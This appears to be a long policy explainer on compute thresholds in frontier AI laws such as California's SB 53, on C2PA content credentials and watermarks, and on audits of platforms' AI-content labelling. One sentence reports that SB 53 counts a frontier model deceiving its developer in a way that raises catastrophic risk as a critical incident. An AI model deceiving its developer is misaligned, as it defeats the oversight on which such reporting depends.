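California's law, SB 53, has two tiers, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as large, and must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk,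 which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send the same office an assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to a separate National Law Review article.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish much of what the EU has them send to regulators. A difference that matters more for compute reporting is that none of the Californian duties above requires a developer to give the state its compute figure. That figure determines whether the law covers a developer, but the developer calculates it privately. If a company wrongly puts itself below the threshold, by mistake or by understating its compute,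 it sends nothing, and the state can't distinguish it from a company that really is below. California has skipped the second of the five steps that any such measure needs, in which the artifact reaches the person who relies on it.

The legislature seems to have noticed part of the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether anyone else can verify the answer.

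New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10^26 threshold, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside evaluation. California dropped a similar requirement from its final text, and New York's signed law left it out too.

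### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States had a national reporting requirement for less than fifteen months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

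The first group was companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to report on:

- their training activities, and how they protected these from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously

For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the line was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

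The second group was anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform about 10^20 operations per second or more. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The government would therefore have known from the cluster reports who was able to cross the reporting threshold for models, including anyone who had failed to report a model.

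In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. In September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting a regular requirement. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell the bureau whether they expected to cross a threshold in the next six months, and they would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review their actions under the revoked order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy.

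Compulsory reporting stopped because the order had been revoked and the proposed rule had never bound anyone. It is harder to establish whether companies kept reporting voluntarily. The reports were confidential, and there seems to be no public count from before the revocation to compare with later reporting.

The government still gets some information through voluntary agreements. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider voluntary framework for such access. But these arrangements cover models that already exist, and nothing in them clearly replaces the reporting on planned training runs under the 2023 order. So the revocation can't serve as a natural test of whether companies' behaviour depended on the rule,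 since nobody published the outcome while it was in force.

The Biden order set its compute threshold as a stopgap until Commerce could set a better one. CSIS traces the thresholds in state bills to that order, so the figure has outlasted the order and is now in the law of three states.

### Frontier models under the line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, which is awkward for those three states. The fact comes from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer about how AI companies might pace their work, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The models below 10^26 FLOP include some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and many used considerably less, according to the passages quoted in the thread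 that backslashN started. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later made clear, so a different way of counting doesn't explain it, at least under California's definition.

Kaplan did not say which models were above the threshold and which were below it, and it would be a mistake to guess. The consequences depend on which duties apply to the company and which apply to the model.

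California's SB 53 applies the duty to have a safety framework to the company. One training run above 10^26 operations is enough, even if the company never released the resulting model. "Most" suggests that at least one Claude model crossed the threshold, in which case Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a framework whatever the size of its other models. A rival that reached the same abilities while keeping every run below 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

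SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the compute threshold, so a developer that releases a model below it has no duty to publish one, even if the model is the best in the world at release. Incident reporting has a similar gap. The law describes critical incidents largely in terms of what a frontier model does, such as deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, so the same behaviour in a model below the threshold might not qualify.

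These gaps make the law less effective at its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and too late. If some of the most capable models fall outside the definition, lawmakers will have the least evidence about the models for which they need it most. A company might choose to publish the same documents for all its models, but the state can't require it to.

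The EU is in a better position because its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the American threshold of 10^26 would miss. How much better is unknown, because Kaplan's "considerably less" than 10^26 could also mean less than 10^25 for any particular model.

The disclosure also showed how little outsiders can tell about training compute. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov, who makes careful estimates of this kind in backslashN's thread, had put one family of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he tried a figure a quarter as large, which required him to change his assumptions about the number format, the utilisation and the ratio of data to parameters. A regulator with only the information he had before the disclosure would have placed those models on the wrong side of the reporting threshold.

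BackslashN worried about international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people assumed, more of the world's unmonitored machines can train one. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then still take 10^26, which is a big project to hide. They disagreed about how far the requirement will keep falling, and nobody in the thread claimed to know.

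### Raise the line or lower it?

Counting compute can let a government learn about a model months before it exists, which no test of the finished model can do, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. The calculation is also simple enough for a small company to do in an afternoon and find that it has no duties. Compute also tracks ability to some extent. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score better on benchmarks.

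But the relation between compute and ability changes as methods improve. If developers get *g* times more from the same compute each year, then a line that is meant to mark a fixed level of ability has to fall, and after *t* years it should be at

```
new line = old line ÷ g^t
```

With *g* = 3, a threshold that started at 10^26 operations should fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. By this calculation, the US threshold has been too high for some time.

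Growth in spending, however, pushes more models over a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's main projection, from May 2025, has the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI believed that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross 10^26, in February 2025. It projected that about 30 models would have crossed by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its cautious scenario gave 10 and 61 for the same dates, and its aggressive scenario gave 80 and 528. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

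These projections cover only "notable" models that developers have made public, and they count models built on the same training run as one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that treated each variant separately would cover more models. The projections also rely on outsiders' estimates of compute. The Claude disclosure suggests these estimates have been too high for at least one leading developer, so the 30 models projected for January 2027 may be an overcount.

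So a regulator has to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered companies small, but lower it to keep catching the same abilities. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a safeguard against the law covering too many developers. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's narrow scope and says the law's value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date. Neither addresses the possibility that the definition might already be too narrow to cover some of the best models.

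The same argument has reached Congress. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added at the end of November that leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

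Kaplan's figure, published four days later, weakens the first half of that argument. If frontier models can use less than 10^26 FLOP, a line at 10^25 is much closer to them than Sacks supposed. But he is still right that a fixed line at 10^25 will cover smaller companies every year. In the hardware example above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will keep falling as chips improve. At the same rate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Whether covering smaller companies does serious harm depends on what the law requires of them, since a two-page notice is a much smaller burden than an annual audit.

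### Other ways to decide who is covered

A revenue test is the easiest to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended adding a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to the state's compute threshold, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final bill raised the minimum to $500 million and required developers who met only the compute test to publish just a high-level transparency report, according to a later analysis by the committee. Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, so only the legislature can now change it.

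Revenue measures how well a company can afford to comply with a rule, but has little to do with how capable its models are. The $500 million test would exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing, and would cover a retailer with large sales and a modest model. Revenue therefore works as a second condition but would be a poor choice for the first.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold based on training spending, like the one in SB 1047, drifts in the opposite direction from a FLOP threshold. At the same assumed price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP today, and it will buy over 2 × 10^26 when chips provide three times as much compute per dollar. A spending threshold therefore exempts increasingly powerful models, but it still covers only companies that can afford to spend that much.

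The law could instead set a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year to meet that threshold by 2030, few enough for any regulator to handle. But someone would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies guard closely. A relative threshold would also stop covering a model once the largest run used more than ten times its compute, even though a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2027 will still be able to do so in 2030.

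Capability tests come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then somebody may have stolen it or started using it inside the company. Also, if the law applies only to models that fail a test of dangerous abilities, every developer must run the test to find out whether the law applies. A compute threshold avoids that expense for the thousands of companies far below it.

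Loss is a more recent suggestion. A model in pretraining assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over a body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. People often convert loss to perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7.

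In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Loss has a major advantage over compute for setting such limits because it falls when a company finds a more efficient method, even if the company uses no more compute.

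One drawback, Kaplan points out, is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so one can compare the shape of two companies' curves but not their height. A legal limit of, say, 1.9 would therefore mean something different at each company until a regulator fixed a standard text and unit. Even then, the text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. Kaplan lists three drawbacks that a complete system would need to mitigate, and says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. Faisal reads him as saying that the idea would not work, which is stronger than Kaplan's own wording.

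The last alternative is to let a regulator decide. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, taking into account its size, its data, its benchmark results and how many people use it. This is the only existing remedy for small but dangerous models. It relies on officials knowing that the model exists and being able to judge it, and companies can't predict the result as they can with a numerical threshold. California may go further and drop the threshold for some purposes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing throughout training and release. That would cover models below 10^26, but it would also affect every small developer Sacks was worried about.

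Much of the difficulty comes from using one threshold both to decide which training runs a government should look at and to impose expensive duties. The threshold for looking can be low, perhaps 10^25 FLOP or less, if it triggers only a short notice giving the compute figure and how it was calculated. If the threshold is set too low, a developer loses a few hours. The expensive duties can then depend on the notice, tests of the finished model and the company's accounts. The EU's system already works partly this way, since the provider notifies first and can argue afterwards. The American states impose the duties without requiring the notice, and until they ask for the figure, they will have to learn from articles like Kaplan's which models their laws don't cover.

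## How to attach a record of origin to an image or video

A content credential is a record of origin stored inside an image or video file, where anyone who receives the file can check it. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-authentication company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to C2PA's news archive. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. The coalition describes the format as opt-in, so any requirement to use it has to come from outside the coalition.

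### Inside the record

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded high street. The generator's software writes a record, which the specification calls a manifest, and embeds it in the file. A simplified version looks like this:

```
Assertions    action: created
              source type: made by a trained model
              hash of the image: 9f2c...41ab
Claim         name of the software, and a hash of each assertion
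Signature     made over the claim with the signer's private key
Certificate   signer's name and public key, issued by an authority
Time-stamp    date of signing, from an independent authority
```

Assertions are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds and lets companies add their own, but only two are required (C2PA, 2025). One lists actions, such as creating or editing the file, and the other holds the hash. For newly made content, the record must also include a source type, according to C2PA's guidance for software developers. The source type shows whether a picture was made entirely by a model, enhanced by AI or captured by a camera. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a record can also mark which part of a picture AI changed.

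Like the hashes in Certificate Transparency's logs, the record's hash changes completely if its input changes at all, even by a single pixel. The record sits inside the file it describes, so the calculation skips the record's own bytes. If someone copies the record from one picture into another, the hash will no longer match.

The claim and the signature make changes to the assertions detectable. If someone changed "made by a trained model" to "captured by a camera", the hash of that assertion would no longer match the one in the claim. Replacing the hash in the claim would invalidate the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

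A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the signer also needs a certificate. An authority issues the certificate after checking the applicant, as with website certificates. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

An ordinary credential becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires. A time-stamp from an independent authority prevents this by showing that the certificate was still valid on the day of signing. Most cameras that sign photos leave the time-stamp out, according to *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026).

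When someone edits a signed picture in software that supports the format, the software adds a new record and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes a photo taken with a Leica M11-P and then cropped and brightened in Adobe's Lightroom. The edited file still contains the camera's record, including the camera model and the capture date.

### What the viewer's software checks

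Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), sets out the checks in roughly this order:

1. Find the newest record in the file and read its claim.
2. Check the signature on the claim.
3. Check the time-stamp.
4. Check whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
5. Compare each assertion with its hash in the claim.
6. Check the records of any ingredients.
7. Compute the hash of the picture itself and compare it with the recorded one.

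The software then returns one of three results, which the programming reference on Docs.rs lists as invalid, valid and trusted. A valid record is intact and has a working signature. A trusted record also has a certificate that leads back to an authority on the trust list. People can generate their own certificates under any name they like and sign with them, so a website that shows the same badge for "valid" and "trusted" would lose most of the protection.

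### What a valid credential proves

A trusted credential proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed the file or its record since. It doesn't prove that the image shows what really happened, and C2PA has never claimed that it does. The Leica photo's credential has the wrong capture date because the photographer hadn't set the camera's clock, and the signature covers that date along with the camera model. A record can also be accurate when the image is misleading, for example when someone photographs a staged scene or a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

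Under the coalition's current rules, only hardware and software sign these records, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. A newspaper that wants its name on a picture adds a separate statement and signs it with a second certificate, which costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose but doesn't judge the quality of their reporting.

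Publishers may want to remove information from the record, because a capture time and location could identify a source to people who want to harm them. Few tools yet support deleting single entries, so IPTC advises publishers to remove the whole record and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects the source, but readers then have to trust the publisher about everything that happened before publication.

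A missing credential is little evidence that an image or video is fake. Fewer than 1% of news images and videos carry one, according to a Reuters Institute figure that Wondrasek cites. IPTC hopes that people will eventually treat a missing credential as a warning, but doing so now would mean distrusting nearly every authentic image and video in the news.

### From the generator to the feed

The picture of the flooded street now has a valid credential. Four things still have to go right before someone on social media sees an AI label on it.

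**The generator has to write the record.** OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add content credentials to pictures from their generators, but someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the record out. Meta AI notes the source type in the file's ordinary metadata, without a C2PA record or signature.

**The record has to survive the upload.** Platforms resize and compress pictures, which changes the bytes so that they no longer match the hash, and many also discard metadata. An older version of C2PA's security guidance states that the format offers no protection against complete removal of the record. IPTC calls the record "removable by design", since many legitimate tools strip metadata and forcing it to persist could cause compatibility problems. A platform can keep the history by reading the record before resizing the picture and signing a new record afterward. Cloudflare,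 which delivers a large share of the web's traffic, has let site owners preserve these records through such changes since February 2025.

**The platform has to read the record.** In March 2026 the publication Indicator tested how platforms handled AI-generated content, and IPTC has explained several of the gaps Indicator found. Instagram seemed to read ordinary metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but missed Google's C2PA records because Google used a more complex version of the format than OpenAI did. IPTC recommends that generators write the source type in both the ordinary metadata and the C2PA record.

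**The platform has to show users the record it reads.** LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on the picture that opens the details when clicked. But it strips the record from the copy it displays, so readers can't download that copy and check the record themselves. Elsewhere on the web, most people don't see the record unless they install a browser extension.

If each step works for 90% of the pictures that reach it, the share that ends up labelled is

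```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%
```

To label 90% of pictures, each of the four steps would have to work about 97.4% of the time. If only half of the records survive uploading and the other three steps stay at 90%, the share of pictures labeled drops to 36%. Even if those three steps worked perfectly, the share would be only 50%.

The AI company controls only the first step, and the platform controls the other three. If a law applied only to AI companies, they could all comply and most pictures could still end up without a label.

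### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can help when the record has been lost. It changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The best-known example is Google's SynthID. Google's Gemini model applies both SynthID and a content credential to the images it generates, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same, according to IPTC.

Some watermarks also carry an identifier. If the signer has stored a copy of the record in an online database, software can use the identifier to retrieve that copy. C2PA calls a credential "durable" if it can be recovered this way. A well-designed watermark can survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots.

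Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. Software computes a compact description of how the picture looks, then searches a database for similar descriptions. A resized copy has a completely different hash from the original but nearly the same fingerprint. The method can confuse similar pictures, such as photos two people took side by side, so C2PA recommends that a person review the match.

| | Signed record | Watermark | Fingerprint |
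|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Attached to the file | In the pixels | In a database |
| Survives resizing | No | Often | Often |
| Who can check it | Anyone | Whoever has the detector | Whoever can search the database |
| Typical failure | The record is missing | The detector misses the signal or sees one that isn't there | The search returns a similar picture |

Watermark detectors work with probabilities, and even a small error rate matters on a large platform. A platform might receive 100 million pictures a day, 10 million of them watermarked. If its detector found 90% of the watermarked pictures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, the platform would correctly label 9 million pictures as AI-generated and wrongly label 90,000. Only about 1% of the labels would be wrong, but those errors would still matter to the people whose pictures were mislabeled.

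Most watermarking systems are proprietary because once a company publishes its method, others can work out how to remove the signal. Adobe published its TrustMark method, and IPTC says that TrustMark can therefore guard only against accidental loss. An outsider can check a signature without the company's help, but to check a secret watermark they need the company's detector and have to take its result on trust. A regulator that relies on watermarks should secure its own access to the detectors.

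Because each method fails in different circumstances, standards bodies and regulators have started to ask for several at once. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content recommends a watermark alongside the signed record, according to IPTC. In the example where half of the records disappear on upload, suppose a watermark detector catches 80% of the pictures that lost theirs. The share of pictures that still carry a usable signal rises from 50% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, and the share that ends up labelled rises from 36% to 66%. This works only if the platform runs the detector, and it doesn't help with pictures whose makers added neither a record nor a watermark.

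Layers can also conflict. A file might have a trusted record from a camera and also test positive for an AI generator's watermark, perhaps because someone photographed a screen or because the detector made a mistake. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends research into displays that separate strong signals from weak ones. A rule that requires layers should also specify what a platform must show when they conflict.

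### Who decides which signers to trust

Somebody has to decide who goes on the trust list, so the format depends on more than technology. C2PA created an official list with version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024 and at first maintained it internally. In mid-2025 it opened a conformance programme, which now controls admission.

Makers of products that write or check credentials can join, as can certificate authorities. Each applicant signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies evidence that it meets the requirements. Products that pass go on a public list. The certificate authority assesses how well a signing product protects its keys and software, and records the resulting security level in the certificate. C2PA froze its older, interim list on 1 January 2026, but credentials signed under that list while it was in force remain valid under the earlier rules.

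This gives C2PA some of the powers of an enforcement body. Its requirements bind companies by contract, and it can refuse them a place on the list. But its authority covers only those who choose to join, so it can't make a generator sign its pictures or stop a platform from stripping the records. Its steering committee includes Google, Sony, Adobe and OpenAI, which all make products that write credentials, so these companies oversee rules they must follow themselves.

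In August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera through a firmware update. After a flaw in the signing process came to light, Nikon suspended the feature, and every certificate was then revoked. The service had still not returned by early 2026, Wondrasek reports.

Several organisations can shut out a signer, with different effects:

- A certificate authority can revoke a certificate. Software that checks for revocation will then reject the credential.
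- C2PA can drop an authority from the trust list. Records from all of that authority's customers may then fall from "trusted" to "valid", even if only one customer did anything wrong.
- A platform or the maker of viewing software can stop accepting a signer, whatever C2PA decides.

Revoking a camera's signing key also affects honest users. If the key is revoked because of a known theft, a time-stamp can prove that a photo is older than the theft. Time-stamps don't help if the camera was flawed from the start, because a forged picture could have an equally early date. Every photo the camera signed is then in doubt, including the genuine ones.

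A popular device is much harder to expel than a specialist camera. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo by default. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) included an AI-generated picture with a credential from a phone camera app that had the programme's highest security rating. Revoking such an app's certificates would cast doubt on its users' genuine photos, but keeping the certificates would let forgeries pass as trusted. Whoever decides will also face commercial pressure that hardly arose with one Nikon model.

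Expulsion also hurts a signer less than it would on the web. A website whose certificate Chrome rejects presumably loses most of its visitors. When a camera loses its certificates, its new photos look like the 99% of news pictures that never had a credential. The penalty will stay mild until viewers, platforms or laws start to treat unsigned pictures differently. If a law required trusted credentials, a company removed from C2PA's list could be in breach of it. Legislators would then need to decide whether a company can appeal against a private coalition's decision, and to whom.

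### Does the format promise too much?

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, which criticised the claims made for digital provenance systems. *Digital Provenance*, an assessment of the technology by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites RAND's criticism as a warning against overstating how much these systems can improve security.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed technical criticism in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They used formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically and testing whether an attacker could break its guarantees. They concluded that the specifications don't achieve the security goals that C2PA claims for them, or some others that such a system needs. They also warned that relying on the format too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers. A companion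 paper by Golaszewski and colleagues shows that the team includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency. That complicates IPTC's argument that reviews by American and allied intelligence agencies are a reason for confidence in the format.

C2PA's main answer to its critics dates from September 2025, so it responds to general objections and doesn't address the formal analysis. C2PA argues that the certificates have been in wide use for over 30 years. It also argues that when a product implements the specification badly, the fault is in the product, and the conformance programme exists to catch it. Finally, it says the format complements fact-checking and media literacy and is "not a cure-all for misinformation". IPTC adds that newer versions have fixed some early problems, for instance by requiring secure time-stamps.

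In its last point, C2PA largely concedes RAND's point. The coalition promises in its own documents only that a record is intact and comes from a known signer, and on that narrow reading it doesn't oversell the record. Its second point is a fair reply to cases like Nikon's, but it doesn't answer Golaszewski and colleagues, who found fault with the specification itself. Any flaws in the specification would remain even if it were implemented perfectly.

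Companies selling products are more likely to overpromise. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro feature that signs the pixel data when someone takes a photo. Apple advertises it with the line "Now you can prove the authenticity of an image taken on iPhone" (quoted in Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). Gregory welcomes the announcement, because his human rights organisation, WITNESS, spent more than a decade asking for such features and spoke to Apple about them around 2016. Apple also promises a way to verify what the camera sensor recorded, which is more accurate, but a buyer could easily take "authenticity" to mean that the events in the picture really happened.

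## Do platforms label AI content when the law requires it?

Social media platforms label some AI content but miss much of it. It is not yet clear how much the law changes this. The EU's rule that AI companies must mark what their systems generate began to apply to existing systems only on 2 December 2026, and California's requirements for platforms begin in 2027. China has required labels since September 2025 and has punished many companies and users, but no one seems to have independently measured how many AI posts there carry a label.

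### Promises and audits

Meta, LinkedIn and Google promised in 2024 to help users recognise AI-generated images and videos. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that about two-thirds explained how they handled AI content.

In October 2025, Indicator tested platforms' promises to label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read content credentials but sometimes use them only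 internally.

For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Labelling depended heavily on which tool made the content and which device Indicator used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC.

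Both tests were fairly easy because the files came from large companies and nobody had tried to disguise them. Someone who wants to deceive people can avoid or remove the marks, so platforms probably catch a smaller share of deliberate fakes.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Instagram's results support him. But the other four platforms all did better in March than in October, even though neither the EU's nor California's labelling duties applied yet. Companies could anticipate those duties, so the laws may still have contributed to the improvement.

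### A larger study

The most thorough measurements come from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which reports two tests on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

In one test, which resembled Indicator's, the researchers asked ten AI tools on 21 September 2026 for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the resulting 17 files from new accounts, but uploaded only the videos to YouTube. A day later, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

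| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The apparent large change in Instagram's labeling rate is uncertain because the two audits used different generators, and the second was so small that a single file moves Instagram's rate by 6 points and YouTube's by more than 12. Labels may also be hard to find. Among the ordinary posts the researchers collected, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. The rest appeared only in the post's description, a click or two away.

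Of the 17 files, 15 carried a machine-readable signal, so few of the failures were due to a missing signal. The platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only four of the eleven from Kling and HappyHorse. Files from those two generators had a metadata tag reading "AIGC - Label 1" but no content credential that the standard checking tool could read. The tag appears to follow China's labelling standard. If so, a company can comply with one country's rule and still produce files that platforms elsewhere don't recognise.

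The researchers also downloaded their own posts and found that most of the original signals had disappeared, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently added a signal showing that it had labelled the file. A picture saved from one of the other platforms and posted again may therefore carry fewer signals that the next platform can use to identify it as AI-generated.

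The second test looked at what people see on the platforms. At the end of August, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched each platform for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they were left with 10,722 posts.

Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk words and 100 from the AI words. They looked for deepfakes, using the EU's definition: generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. They found 75, including fabricated war footage. Of the 43 from the risk words, 14 (33%) carried an AI label, counting any that users had added with the platform's labelling function. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

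There were only 43 cases, so the true rate for posts like these could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The reviewers also counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had not identified as AI had an AI label, which shows that platforms can sometimes detect AI content that trained people miss.

Both tests took place during the EU's grace period, when existing generators did not yet have to mark their output. The duty to label deepfakes had begun on 2 August, but it covers only content made from that date. At least 43% of the posts in the full dataset were from before July. The study is therefore a baseline for judging the law later, and the researchers say they did not assess legal compliance.

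Platforms' own reports could not have shown whether they label AI content when the law requires it. The EU requires platforms to send their moderation decisions to a public database, but the database has no filter for labeling decisions. Only Instagram's entries can be usefully broken down for synthetic media, and 99.97% of those decisions were to remove a post or show it to fewer people.

### China's procedure

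The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They divide the work as follows:

1. The company that provides the AI tool writes a hidden label into the file's metadata, giving its name or code and a number for the content. If the content could confuse the public, the company must also add a visible label.
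2. An app store asks whether an app generates AI content and checks its labelling materials before listing it.
3. Anyone who posts AI content declares it.
4. The platform checks the metadata. It tells viewers that the content is AI-generated if the metadata says so, or that it may be if only the user has declared it. If neither is the case but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected.
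5. The internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities deal with violations under other laws.

A compulsory technical standard specifies how content must be labelled. Label text on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, according to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*. An audio clip can carry "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short) instead of a spoken notice.

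This rule is much fuller than the EU's or California's, but a user can ask an AI company for a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record for at least six months, and the hidden label stays in the file.

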